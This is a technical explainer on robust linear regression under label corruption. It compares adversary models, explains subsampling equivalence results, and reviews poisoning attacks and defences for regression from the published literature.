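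*RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies time series in which each state is a linear function of the previous state plus noise. Every state is the label in one equation and the feature vector in the next, so one corrupted state damages two equations. The paper proves an error bound for corrupted values of any size, but only when the adversary picks the corrupted time steps independently of the data. The bound therefore doesn't cover an adversary that uses the data to pick the most informative time steps.

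## Two meanings of "oblivious" in robust statistics

Two results about oblivious adversaries seem to conflict, but both are correct because they use "oblivious" in different senses. With noisy labels and Gaussian features, the regression error tends to zero against an oblivious adversary that adds its corruptions to the labels, but stays at order σα against a fully adaptive one. Blanc and Valiant prove that oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equivalent, apart from a polynomial increase in the amount of data.

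In regression, "oblivious" means that the adversary knows nothing about the features of the points it corrupts. For Blanc and Valiant, it means that the adversary commits to a rule for corrupting points before the sample is drawn. The rule can still depend on the features, for example by targeting points whose feature exceeds 3. Such an adversary is sample-oblivious, and one that sees the sample before corrupting it is sample-adaptive.

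### A price for every change

Blanc and Valiant describe an adversary by a cost function ρ, where ρ(z, z′) is the price of changing the data point z into z′. A data point here is a feature vector together with its label. Leaving a point unchanged costs nothing, and an infinite price forbids a change. If the adversary may corrupt only labels, at rate α, the prices are

- 0 if z′ = z,
- 1/α if z′ has the same features as z but a different label,
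- ∞ if the features differ.

Both adversaries are limited to an average cost of 1 per point, but the limit applies to different kinds of changes. For the sample-adaptive adversary, it applies to changes to the drawn sample. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 points, the total cost can be at most 1,000 and each changed label has a cost of 10, so this adversary can change any 100 labels.

The sample-oblivious adversary changes the distribution. It fixes a possibly random rule that turns clean points into corrupted ones, and the expected price of applying the rule to a random clean point must be at most 1. With α = 0.1, the rule may therefore change a random point's label with probability at most 0.1. The learner receives independent points after the rule has been applied to them.

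Other cost functions describe other familiar adversaries. If every change costs 1/α, including changes to the features, the sample-adaptive adversary is the "nasty" adversary from learning theory. To model an adversary that deletes points, Blanc and Valiant add a blank symbol to the set of possible data points and let the adversary turn any point into a blank at cost 1/α. In Huber's model, a fraction α of the points start out as blanks, and the adversary fills them in at zero cost.

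### Protecting an algorithm by subsampling

Whether the adversary sees the sample matters a great deal for some algorithms. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that receives coin flips and outputs yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million fair flips, it outputs yes about 1% of the time. A sample-oblivious adversary with α = 0.1 can bias the coin, but the number of heads still varies by several hundred from sample to sample, so the chance of a yes stays near 1%. A sample-adaptive adversary can count the heads and get whichever output it wants by changing at most 50 flips.

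The remedy is to collect many more flips than the algorithm needs, let the adversary corrupt them, and run the algorithm on a random subset. The adversary can't predict how many heads the subset will contain, so the chance of a yes returns to about 1%. Blanc and Valiant call this step a subsampling filter. They prove that if an algorithm uses n points, it is enough to draw them at random from a corrupted sample of size

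m = O(n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴).

Here D is the number of values the adversary can give to a single point, counting its original value, and δ is the tolerance. The theorem applies to any event that depends on the algorithm's output, such as an error above some level r. The highest probability a sample-adaptive adversary can give this event, when the learner subsamples from m points, is within δ of the highest probability a sample-oblivious adversary can give it with n points. An algorithm that fails at most 1% of the time against sample-oblivious corruption therefore fails at most 1% + δ of the time against sample-adaptive corruption at the same α.

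If the adversary can change only labels, D is the number of possible label values, regardless of the number of features. It is 2 for yes-or-no labels and 2^64 for labels stored as 64-bit numbers. For a regression on n = 1,000 points with 64-bit labels and δ = 0.1, the formula gives m ≈ 2 × 10^19, ignoring constants. Nobody can collect that much data, so the theorem mainly helps establish which guarantees are possible.

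Blanc and Valiant also recommend that users who are unsure which adversary they face try subsampling. But an algorithm that runs on n of m points has the random error of only n points, so subsampling would reduce accuracy without any benefit for a user whose estimator already withstands a fully adaptive adversary.

### Why subsampling works

Blanc and Valiant use another coin example to rule out a direct proof, which would match every sample-adaptive strategy with one sample-oblivious strategy that gives the subsample the same distribution. Suppose the clean points are fair coin flips and the adversary may change half of them. A sample-adaptive adversary can check which side is more common and turn every coin to that side. Two flips drawn from the result are always equal, with two heads half the time and two tails the other half. A sample-oblivious adversary can't produce this pattern, because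 its flips are independent draws from a single distribution.

However, a sample-oblivious adversary could first toss its own coin and then commit to "all heads" or "all tails". Each rule changes half of the clean flips on average, which is within budget, and the random choice between them reproduces the subsample exactly. Choosing a rule at random can't do more harm than always using the most harmful rule, so a guarantee that holds against each individual rule also covers random mixtures of rules.

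Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every sample-adaptive strategy is approximately such a mixture. To construct the mixture, they reveal k random points of the corrupted sample and treat the information in them as the adversary's prior commitment. In the coin example, one revealed flip is enough because it determines all the others. In general, the proof must establish two facts about the points that remain hidden.

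The n sampled points must be nearly independent of one another. The clean points were independent, and the adversary has only D options for each, so on average a corrupted point carries at most about ln D nats of information about the others. Revealing points gradually uses up this shared information. After k ≈ n² ln D/δ² points have been revealed, a random set of n further points is independent up to an error of order δ.

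The hidden points must also have a distribution that a sample-oblivious adversary is allowed to produce. This could fail because, once we know the revealed points, the clean points may no longer look like typical draws. But k revealed points carry at most about k ln D units of information about the m clean points, so they reveal little about any one of them when m is large. The resulting error for n points is of order n√(k ln D/m). Setting this equal to δ, with the value of k above, gives m of order n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴.

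The converse is easier to show. A sample-adaptive adversary can apply any sample-oblivious rule point by point. By chance, this may change more points than its budget allows, but undoing about √m of the changes is enough on average, and a small random subsample is unlikely to contain any of the points whose changes were undone.

### What each kind of ignorance costs the adversary

When only labels can change, a sample-oblivious rule can use a point's features and clean label to determine whether to corrupt the label and what to replace it with. The adversary is therefore at least as powerful as varying-rate contamination, and it can choose the two-model attack, which rules out consistency, before any data are drawn.

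Seeing the sample gives the adversary little extra power. For Gaussian features, varying-rate contamination and the fully adaptive adversary have the same minimax rate, so the sample-oblivious adversary, which lies between them, has it too. This holds without the learner subsampling or using extra data. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, observe that the same appears to be true of a range of robust estimation problems, including linear regression. They say this has led to the conventional wisdom that adaptivity gives the adversary no additional power.

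The oblivious adversary of the regression literature is much weaker, and no cost function describes it. A cost function that lets the adversary add either 5 or −5 to any label also lets it add 5 where x is positive and −5 where x is negative, at the same cost. The regression definition forbids this because it requires the corruption to be independent of the features. The equivalence theorem therefore does not apply to consistency results for the oblivious adversary in regression.

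Committing to values in advance is also different from committing to a rule. Canonne and colleagues define an oblivious adversary that chooses αn positions and the replacement values before the clean points exist. If it could replace only labels, it would be the oblivious adversary of Mukhoty and colleagues. But Canonne and colleagues let it replace whole data points, so it doesn't need to know the original features. To support a slope of −1, it can write the record (3, −3) as many times as its budget allows. If it could replace only labels, it would have to write −3 without knowing whether x is 3 or −3.

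The table shows what each adversary may use when it decides whether to corrupt a point and what to write there.

| Adversary (labels only) | Information about the point itself | Information about other points |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, as in regression | None | None |
| Uniform-rate | Used for the label | None |
| Partially adaptive | Used for the label | Used for the label |
| Sample-oblivious | Used for position and label | None |
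| Fully adaptive | Used for position and label | Used for position and label |

Blanc and Valiant's theorem connects the sample-oblivious and fully adaptive adversaries, which differ only in the last column. Uniform-rate contamination and the partially adaptive adversary also differ only in that column, which suggests that the theorem should connect them too.

### Fitting the partially adaptive adversary into the framework

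Blanc and Valiant do not discuss an adversary with fixed positions and clean features, so the following application is an inference from their theorem. The theorem is difficult to apply here because a cost function allows the adversary to choose which points to change, while the partially adaptive adversary has to accept random positions.

The solution is to add a random mark to each data point. The mark is "corruptible" with probability α, independently of the features and the clean label. The adversary may change the labels of corruptible points but nothing else, and the learner's algorithm ignores the marks. Blanc and Valiant use the same device for Huber's model, where the adversary may fill in only the points marked as blank.

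A sample-oblivious adversary with these prices has to corrupt points at the same rate α for all features. For each corruptible point, it can draw a new label from a distribution that depends on the features. This is exactly uniform-rate contamination. (The rule may also use the clean label, but this doesn't matter because the new label replaces it.)

A sample-adaptive adversary sees every point and every mark, and chooses all the new labels together. It is the partially adaptive adversary, except that the number of corruptible labels varies by about √m around αm. This variation hardly matters because a subsample of n points is unlikely to include any of the labels that make up the difference. The number of options D is again the number of possible label values.

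Any guarantee under uniform-rate contamination therefore also holds against the partially adaptive adversary, up to the tolerance δ, if the learner subsamples from polynomially more data. Joint corruption can break the guarantee for algorithms that split the data into batches, but running the whole algorithm on a small random subsample restores it.

In the consistency result under uniform-rate contamination, the error is of order σα/√log(n/d) at a fixed α and for large samples. A learner with m points who uses only about m^(1/4) of them divides the logarithm by about four, so the error only roughly doubles, ignoring the dependence on D and δ. The direct argument for truncated regression depth avoids this increase, so subsampling is more useful for algorithms that have no such argument.

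The marks can't help with the fully adaptive adversary because they are independent of the features, so the adversary can't pick the most informative points. Subsampling doesn't help either, because a random subsample contains about the same proportion of corrupted labels among the extreme points as the full data set does.

### How much extra data is necessary

Blanc and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that agnostic learning, a standard model in which a fraction of the labels may be wrong, has a sample-oblivious definition, but that many papers explain it with an adversary who edits labels after seeing them. They proved that the two versions are equivalent for statistical query algorithms, which need no subsampling. For other algorithms, they proved equivalence when the adversary can only add points. They conjectured that subsampling makes the two versions equivalent for every reasonable kind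 of corruption.

Adding points is the easier case because the points an adversary may add don't depend on the clean sample. An adversary that deletes points or changes labels has to know the clean sample to tell whether a change is useful. Blanc and Valiant needed a different proof for these cases.

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this with a problem where the data are drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to M, the learner has to estimate the size of the subset, and the adversary may delete half of the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about √M draws are enough against a sample-oblivious adversary, because the learner can look for repeated numbers, which appear earlier when the subset is small. A sample-adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, and the learner then needs about M draws. A general theorem therefore has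 to allow m to be at least of order n², up to logarithms. Blanc and Valiant prove that n⁴ is enough.

Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a more standard problem, Gaussian mean testing. The learner receives d-dimensional Gaussian data with identity covariance, and has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance Δ from zero. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples needed against a sample-adaptive adversary is

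max(√d/Δ², dα²/Δ⁴),

while against their oblivious adversary it is

max(√d/Δ², dα³/Δ⁴, min(d^(2/3)α^(2/3)/Δ^(8/3), dα/Δ²)).

If α and Δ are both close to 1/√d, these come to d² and d^(3/2), so a problem that takes n samples against the oblivious adversary takes about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. With d = 10,000 and a corruption rate of about 1%, that is about a hundred million samples instead of a million.

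The gap arises because a natural test adds up all the points and checks whether the sum is unusually long. To fool this test, the adversary tries to make the sum of its points align with the sum of the clean points, or oppose it. If the adversary chooses its points without seeing the clean ones, the correlation between the two sums is about 1/√d, or 0.01 in this example. An adversary that sees the clean points can make the correlation as large as 1.

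Estimating the mean has no such gap, since it takes about d/Δ² samples against either adversary. Testing can take fewer samples than estimation only because it is a simpler problem. The gap in testing also seems to disappear when the algorithm must be fast. Canonne and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomial tests need as many samples against the oblivious adversary as against the adaptive one, which is evidence that all efficient tests do.

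For a simpler testing problem, the sample-adaptive adversary's advantage can be bounded by a slightly higher corruption rate instead of a polynomial increase in data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies a learner who has to decide which of two known distributions generated the data, whereas in mean testing the learner doesn't know the direction of the mean. Up to a constant factor, the learner needs no more samples against a sample-adaptive adversary with α = 10% than against a sample-oblivious one with α = 10.1%. But the paper also gives pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in α raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor.

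### When a point can take infinitely many values

The formula for m contains ln D, which is infinite if the adversary can choose from infinitely many values. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that the equivalence between sample-oblivious and sample-adaptive adversaries can then fail. The paper constructs a family of distributions with no limit on the number of possible values. A learner can estimate any member of the family from clean data, or from data to which a sample-oblivious adversary has added points. But if the adversary is sample-adaptive, no learner can guarantee an error within a constant multiple of the corruption rate, however much data it has.

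Their proof constructs an adversary that adds points by reversing one that deletes them. Suppose deleting some points from a sample of distribution Q would make it look like a sample of P. An adversary that can only add points can start with a sample of P and add the kind of points the other adversary would have deleted. The result looks like a sample of Q, so the learner can't tell whether the data came from P or Q.

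Regression labels are real numbers, so they also have infinitely many possible values in theory. Blanc and Valiant deal with this by rounding. An algorithm that reads only b bits of each label can distinguish at most 2^b values, so ln D is at most about 0.7b. A polynomial-time algorithm can read only polynomially many bits, so m stays polynomial. The counterexample therefore doesn't affect regression algorithms run with limited precision, and Lechner and colleagues themselves call their problem "somewhat contrived".

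### Malicious noise and a second meaning of "partially adaptive"

Malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, lies between sample-oblivious and sample-adaptive corruption. Coin flips determine which points the adversary may replace, and the points arrive one at a time. When the adversary replaces a point, it knows all the earlier points but none of the later ones.

Blanc and Valiant call this adversary "partially adaptive" because it sees only part of the sample when it makes a choice. In regression, the partially adaptive adversary sees the whole sample, and is called "partially" adaptive because it can use this knowledge to change only the labels, not the positions. The online regression model of Chen and colleagues is closer to malicious noise, since the adversary knows only the past when it chooses a label.

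Malicious noise is equivalent to both the sample-oblivious adversary in Huber's model and the sample-adaptive adversary that adds points. The malicious adversary can imitate the sample-oblivious one by drawing every corrupted point from the same fixed distribution. The sample-adaptive adversary can imitate the malicious one by ignoring what it knows about later points. The malicious adversary therefore lies between the other two in strength, and since subsampling makes those two equivalent, all three are equivalent. The same reasoning applies to label-only corruption with random marks, where an adversary that knows only the past lies between uniform-rate contamination and the partially adaptive adversary.

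This doesn't contradict the large gap that Blanc and colleagues found between malicious and nasty noise for efficient learners when the feature distribution is known. The nasty adversary has two advantages over the malicious one, seeing the whole sample and choosing which clean examples to remove. Subsampling removes only the first advantage. A sample-oblivious nasty adversary can still remove all clean examples of a certain kind, while malicious noise removes clean examples at random.

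The malicious adversary can sometimes make up for this by adding points. Blanc and colleagues consider algorithms for yes-or-no labels that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding a "yes" and a "no" with the same features doesn't change the output. Against such an algorithm, the malicious adversary can cancel any clean example by adding a copy with the opposite label. It needs a second corruption to add a false example, whereas the nasty adversary can replace a clean example with a false one in a single corruption. Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate α can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at rate cα, for any fixed c below one half.

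An adversary that can change only labels can't do this. To cancel a clean record at x = 12, it would need another record at x = 12, and it can't create one.

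## Choosing an adversary model for a data source and testing against it

Whether a corrupter can create records or only change the labels of existing ones depends on how an organisation gathers its data, as do the other differences between adversaries. Corrupted labels can look exactly like clean ones, so a user can't choose an adversary model from the data alone and has to consider how the data was gathered.

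All three standard adversaries leave the features alone. That is a fair assumption if the features come from somewhere the corrupter can't reach, such as a land register that supplies floor areas while sellers report the prices. If the same person or device supplies both, the label-only guarantees don't apply. When the features are trustworthy, three questions narrow down the model:

1. Are some records more likely to be wrong than others because of their features, true labels or noise? If so, only a guarantee against the fully adaptive adversary is safe.
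2. If every record is equally likely to be wrong, can the wrong label depend on that record's features? If so, the source fits uniform-rate contamination, or the partially adaptive adversary if the corrupter can also see other people's records.
3. If the wrong labels have nothing to do with the features, does the fault add an amount to the true label or overwrite it? The strongest results for the oblivious adversary cover only added amounts.

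Access to other people's records matters much less than the power to favour certain records, which can stop the error from tending to zero.

### Faulty sensors

If a loose connection adds an offset to a sensor's readings at random moments, whatever the conditions, the right model is the oblivious adversary, the weakest of the three. Suppose there are 10 centred features and 1% of 10,000 readings are 1,000σ too high. Least squares then has an error of about 3.2σ, a hundred times its error on clean data, while least absolute deviations has an error of about 0.04σ.

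A sensor that reports 0 when it fails overwrites the label, so the results for corruption that adds an amount to the label don't cover it. If genuine zeros are rare and failures are unrelated to the conditions, the user can delete the records labeled 0.

The user can partly check the oblivious model by comparing the features of the visibly faulty records with those of the rest. If the sensor fails mostly in frost and temperature is one of the features, the oblivious model is wrong. The check does not cover faults that leave a plausible reading.

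### A sensor that saturates

When a sensor reaches the end of its range, the resulting errors depend on the features, even though nobody intends any harm. *Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2020) names saturated measurement devices as a common reason why data sets lack extreme labels, and notes that standard methods usually give biased results on such data.

An accelerometer with a range of ±c records the limit whenever the true value lies beyond it. If its readings are regressed on one Gaussian feature, with a true slope of 2 and no noise, the saturated readings are those with the largest |x|, and they all pull the estimated slope down. A fully adaptive adversary attacking least absolute deviations would corrupt the same records. The estimator therefore recovers the slope of 2 only while fewer than 23.9% of the readings saturate, the same limit as against that adversary. Above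 this limit, saturation does less damage than the adversary because the corrupted readings are always ±c. With 30% of readings saturated, the estimate is 1.76, whereas an adversary corrupting 30% could produce any slope.

Noise makes things worse. With σ = 1 and 20% of the readings at the limit, the estimates converge to these values as n grows:

| Treatment of the saturated readings | Estimated slope (true slope 2) |
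|---|---|
| Keep them, least squares | 1.60 |
| Keep them, least absolute deviations | 1.64 |
| Discard them, least squares | 1.59 |

The error of least absolute deviations stays at 0.36 as more data is added, whereas a user who assumed an oblivious adversary would expect it to vanish. Discarding the saturated readings doesn't help, because it makes the noise in the remaining data depend on the features. When the prediction is close to the limit, a record is kept only if its noise pushes the reading away from the limit.

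Even the varying-rate contamination model of Diakonikolas and colleagues doesn't strictly describe this sensor, because it doesn't let the chance of corruption depend on the noise. Of the models discussed here that leave the features clean, only those that let corruption depend on both the features and the noise cover saturation. The standard one is the fully adaptive adversary.

A user who knows how the fault works can do much better than a worst-case guarantee. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for truncated regression, where the affected records are missing altogether. This problem is harder than censored regression, where the features of those records are still available. The algorithm's error falls like √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors and under some assumptions about the data. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation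 Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) studies the case where a record appears only if its label lies in a set unknown to the learner.

Errors that depend on the features don't always bias the estimate. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026), a paper on selecting promising candidates, simulates measurement error with about five times more spread where responses are high than where they are low. In linear regression, such errors would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because at every feature value they are as often positive as negative. Saturation does bias the estimate, because near the limit all its errors have the same sign.

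### A random subset of compromised contributors

Suppose malware infects a tenth of the users who report labels, and the attacker cannot choose which tenth. If every user's records look much like everyone else's, the attacker is a partially adaptive adversary.

Assuming an oblivious adversary here leads to far too much confidence. At α = 0.1 and n/d = 10^8, contributors who read their own features before writing labels can make the error of least absolute deviations about a thousand times larger than the oblivious rate. If they make up more than half of the users, they can impose any model they agree on.

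Records from the same contributor often resemble each other, so corrupting a random set of contributors is not the same as corrupting a random set of records. Suppose 20 clinics send equally many records, and the feature is always ±1 in 19 of them but ±20 in one specialist clinic. Two clinics, chosen at random, are compromised and label their records with a rival model. The specialist clinic has more weight in least absolute deviations than all the others together, so the estimator returns the rival model whenever that clinic is one of the two, which happens 10% of the time however many records each clinic sends. If a random 10% of individual records were corrupted instead, failure would be practically impossible in a large sample. The fully adaptive model is therefore safer when contributors are few or very unequal.

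*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) treats each contributor's data as a separate task, with coefficients that vary around a common centre, and corrupts whole tasks. In a linear simulation with 40 tasks of 50 points and 50 features each, its method's "global" error rose only from 0.317 to 0.365 as the share of corrupted tasks went from zero to 25%, while plain averaging over the tasks became unstable. A related test with yes-or-no labels corrupted a random subset of tasks by reversing their coefficients and shifting their features, so it went beyond label corruption.

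### An insider with write access

An employee who can read and edit every row is a fully adaptive adversary, even if they know no statistics. For example, someone who inflates only the largest deals is choosing which rows to corrupt based on their labels.

Assuming a partially adaptive adversary would be dangerous when an insider can choose which records to edit. Under that assumption, least absolute deviations recovers w* from noiseless data with 30% of the labels corrupted. But an insider who edits the 30% of records with the most weight can make least absolute deviations return any model.

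An insider with write access can also edit any number of labels, so the user needs some other reason to believe in a particular α, such as a random audit. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random labels against the original invoices. If 1% of all labels were wrong, the chance of finding no mismatch would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a clean audit is good evidence that α is below 1%. The audit works against any kind of adversary, as long as the auditor draws the sample after the edits and the insider can't alter the invoices.

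An organisation can also limit what an insider can do in advance, by letting employees edit only records assigned to them at random. A dishonest employee then can't choose the positions, and is a partially adaptive adversary with α no larger than their share of the records.

### How security specialists classify attackers

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to query the model. Gray-box attackers are in between, and may for example have data from the same distribution as the training set. The adversaries in regression correspond roughly to these categories:

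| Adversary | Knowledge category | Records whose labels it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Black-box, without queries | Fixed in advance |
| Sample-oblivious | Gray-box | Chosen by a rule fixed in advance |
| Partially adaptive | White-box | Fixed in advance |
| Fully adaptive | White-box | Any αn |

The knowledge categories therefore can't separate the partially adaptive adversary from the fully adaptive one. The taxonomy lists an attacker's capabilities separately from its knowledge, including control over a subset of the training data, but it doesn't distinguish attackers who can choose that subset from attackers who can't. Another entry, "label limit", covers attackers who can change features but not labels, the reverse of the restriction in this problem. Knowing that a security assessment assumed a white-box attacker is therefore not enough to tell whether least absolute deviations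 tolerates 50% corruption or 23.9%.

The saturating sensor has no place in the taxonomy at all, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an attacker.

### Nine simulated adversaries

Researchers usually test a robust method by simulating a few attacks. Mukhoty and colleagues ran each of the nine attacks described earlier with two starting points for the algorithms, a random one and the rival model, for a total of 18 combinations.

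One rule for choosing which labels to corrupt is to pick the points with the highest leverage scores. If the feature vectors are the rows of a matrix X, the score of point i is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which is large for points far from the centre of the data. This attack can be weaker than the strongest fully adaptive attack because the score does not depend on the direction in which the adversary wants to move the estimate. With 10 Gaussian features, a long feature vector may have only a small projection on that direction.

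For least absolute deviations, the strength of an attack depends on the share of the total weight that the corrupted points hold in the direction from w* to the rival model. The approximate shares for 15% corruption are:

| Positions | Corrupted labels | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Rival model or flipped sign | 15% |
| Highest leverage | Rival model or flipped sign | 20% |
| Largest labels | Random rival model | 25% |
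| Largest labels | Flipped sign | 35% |

Flipping the sign of a noiseless label turns it into the prediction of the rival model −w*. The points with the largest projections on w* have the largest labels, so flipping those labels is the best way to use the budget in favor of −w*. Any 15% of the points hold at most about 35% of the weight.

SVAM generally did best across the combinations. Tukey's bisquare, an older method that ignores points with errors beyond a cut-off, did not converge well when the adversary corrupted the largest labels, unless it replaced them with a constant. This is encouraging for SVAM, since 15% is far above its guaranteed rate against the fully adaptive adversary. But every share in the table is below one half, so least absolute deviations should also recover w* from each of these attacks. A test at 15% can't distinguish SVAM from a method that breaks down at 23.9%.

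### A poisoning attack on real data

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that adapts to the data and the learning algorithm. It is stronger than label corruption because it adds whole records, including their features. With features and labels scaled to between 0 and 1, the attack works as follows.

1. Copy some random training records and replace each label y with 1 − y, or with that value rounded to 0 or 1.
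2. Refit the regression with these records included, and calculate how a small change to each of them would affect the refitted model's error on clean data.
3. Change the features, and usually the labels as well, in the direction that increases this error.
4. Repeat until the error stops growing.

The attack was tested on medical, loan and house-price data, with poisoned records making up 4% to 20% of the training set. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose by a factor of about 156. The medical model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. With LASSO, a regression with a penalty that favours few non-zero coefficients, 20% poisoning changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients, and 8% poisoning changed it by at least 75% for half of them.

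Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepares the poisoned records using a substitute data set instead of the real training set. They call this attacker black-box, but it knows the features and the algorithm, so it would count as gray-box in the 2025 taxonomy. In ten of twelve comparisons, this attack produced between 0.88 and 1.31 times the error of the original attack. Keeping the training set secret therefore gave little protection, just as hiding w* gives little protection when an attacker can estimate it.

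On the house-price data, the attack raised one model's mean squared error sixtyfold, and switching to Huber regression as a defence more than tripled that higher error. This is little evidence of how Huber regression performs under label corruption, because the attack could place records at extreme feature values, where the method is known to be weak.

The same paper's defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors, as TORRENT does. In most experiments, its error was within 1% of the error without poisoning, but the user has to specify how many records are poisoned. If there is one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the best possible solution provably has a mean squared error at most 1.25 times the original model's on a subset containing 80% of the clean records, ignoring any penalty term. However, the algorithm may not find that solution, and the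 guarantee doesn't cover the other 20%, which could be the most informative records.

### What a method proves by surviving an attack

The error that a simulated attack causes is a lower bound on the method's worst-case error. If the attack succeeds, its corruption rate is also an upper limit on the rate that the method can tolerate. An unsuccessful attack doesn't show that the method can tolerate that rate, because another choice of positions or labels might succeed.

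A proof gives a lower bound on the corruption rate an estimator tolerates, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For least absolute deviations with Gaussian features, the two bounds meet at 23.9%. For SVAM against a fully adaptive adversary, the limits discussed here place the tolerated rate between 0.36% and 50%. Withstanding nine attacks at 15% corruption doesn't narrow that range, though it suggests that the lower end is pessimistic.

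Testing a defence on more data sets doesn't show how well it withstands attacks that weren't tested. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, evaluated a defence on 26 data sets and concluded that it mitigates "the considered attacks". This wording is suitably careful, since an attacker who knows the defence may try a different attack. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, and describe how Tramèr and co-authors circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Those defences were meant to protect trained models against manipulated inputs, but the same caution applies to corrupted training labels.

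A user can run a similar test on their own features. Since the true model behind real data is unknown, the user has to generate labels from a plausible w* with realistic noise, corrupt them as the chosen adversary could, and raise α until the method fails. The attack should suit the method. Against least absolute deviations, for example, the user should corrupt the points with the largest projections on the direction of the rival model, and try several directions. The user should also try rivals close to w*, because a method that rejects labels 100σ from the truth may still accept labels 2σ from it.
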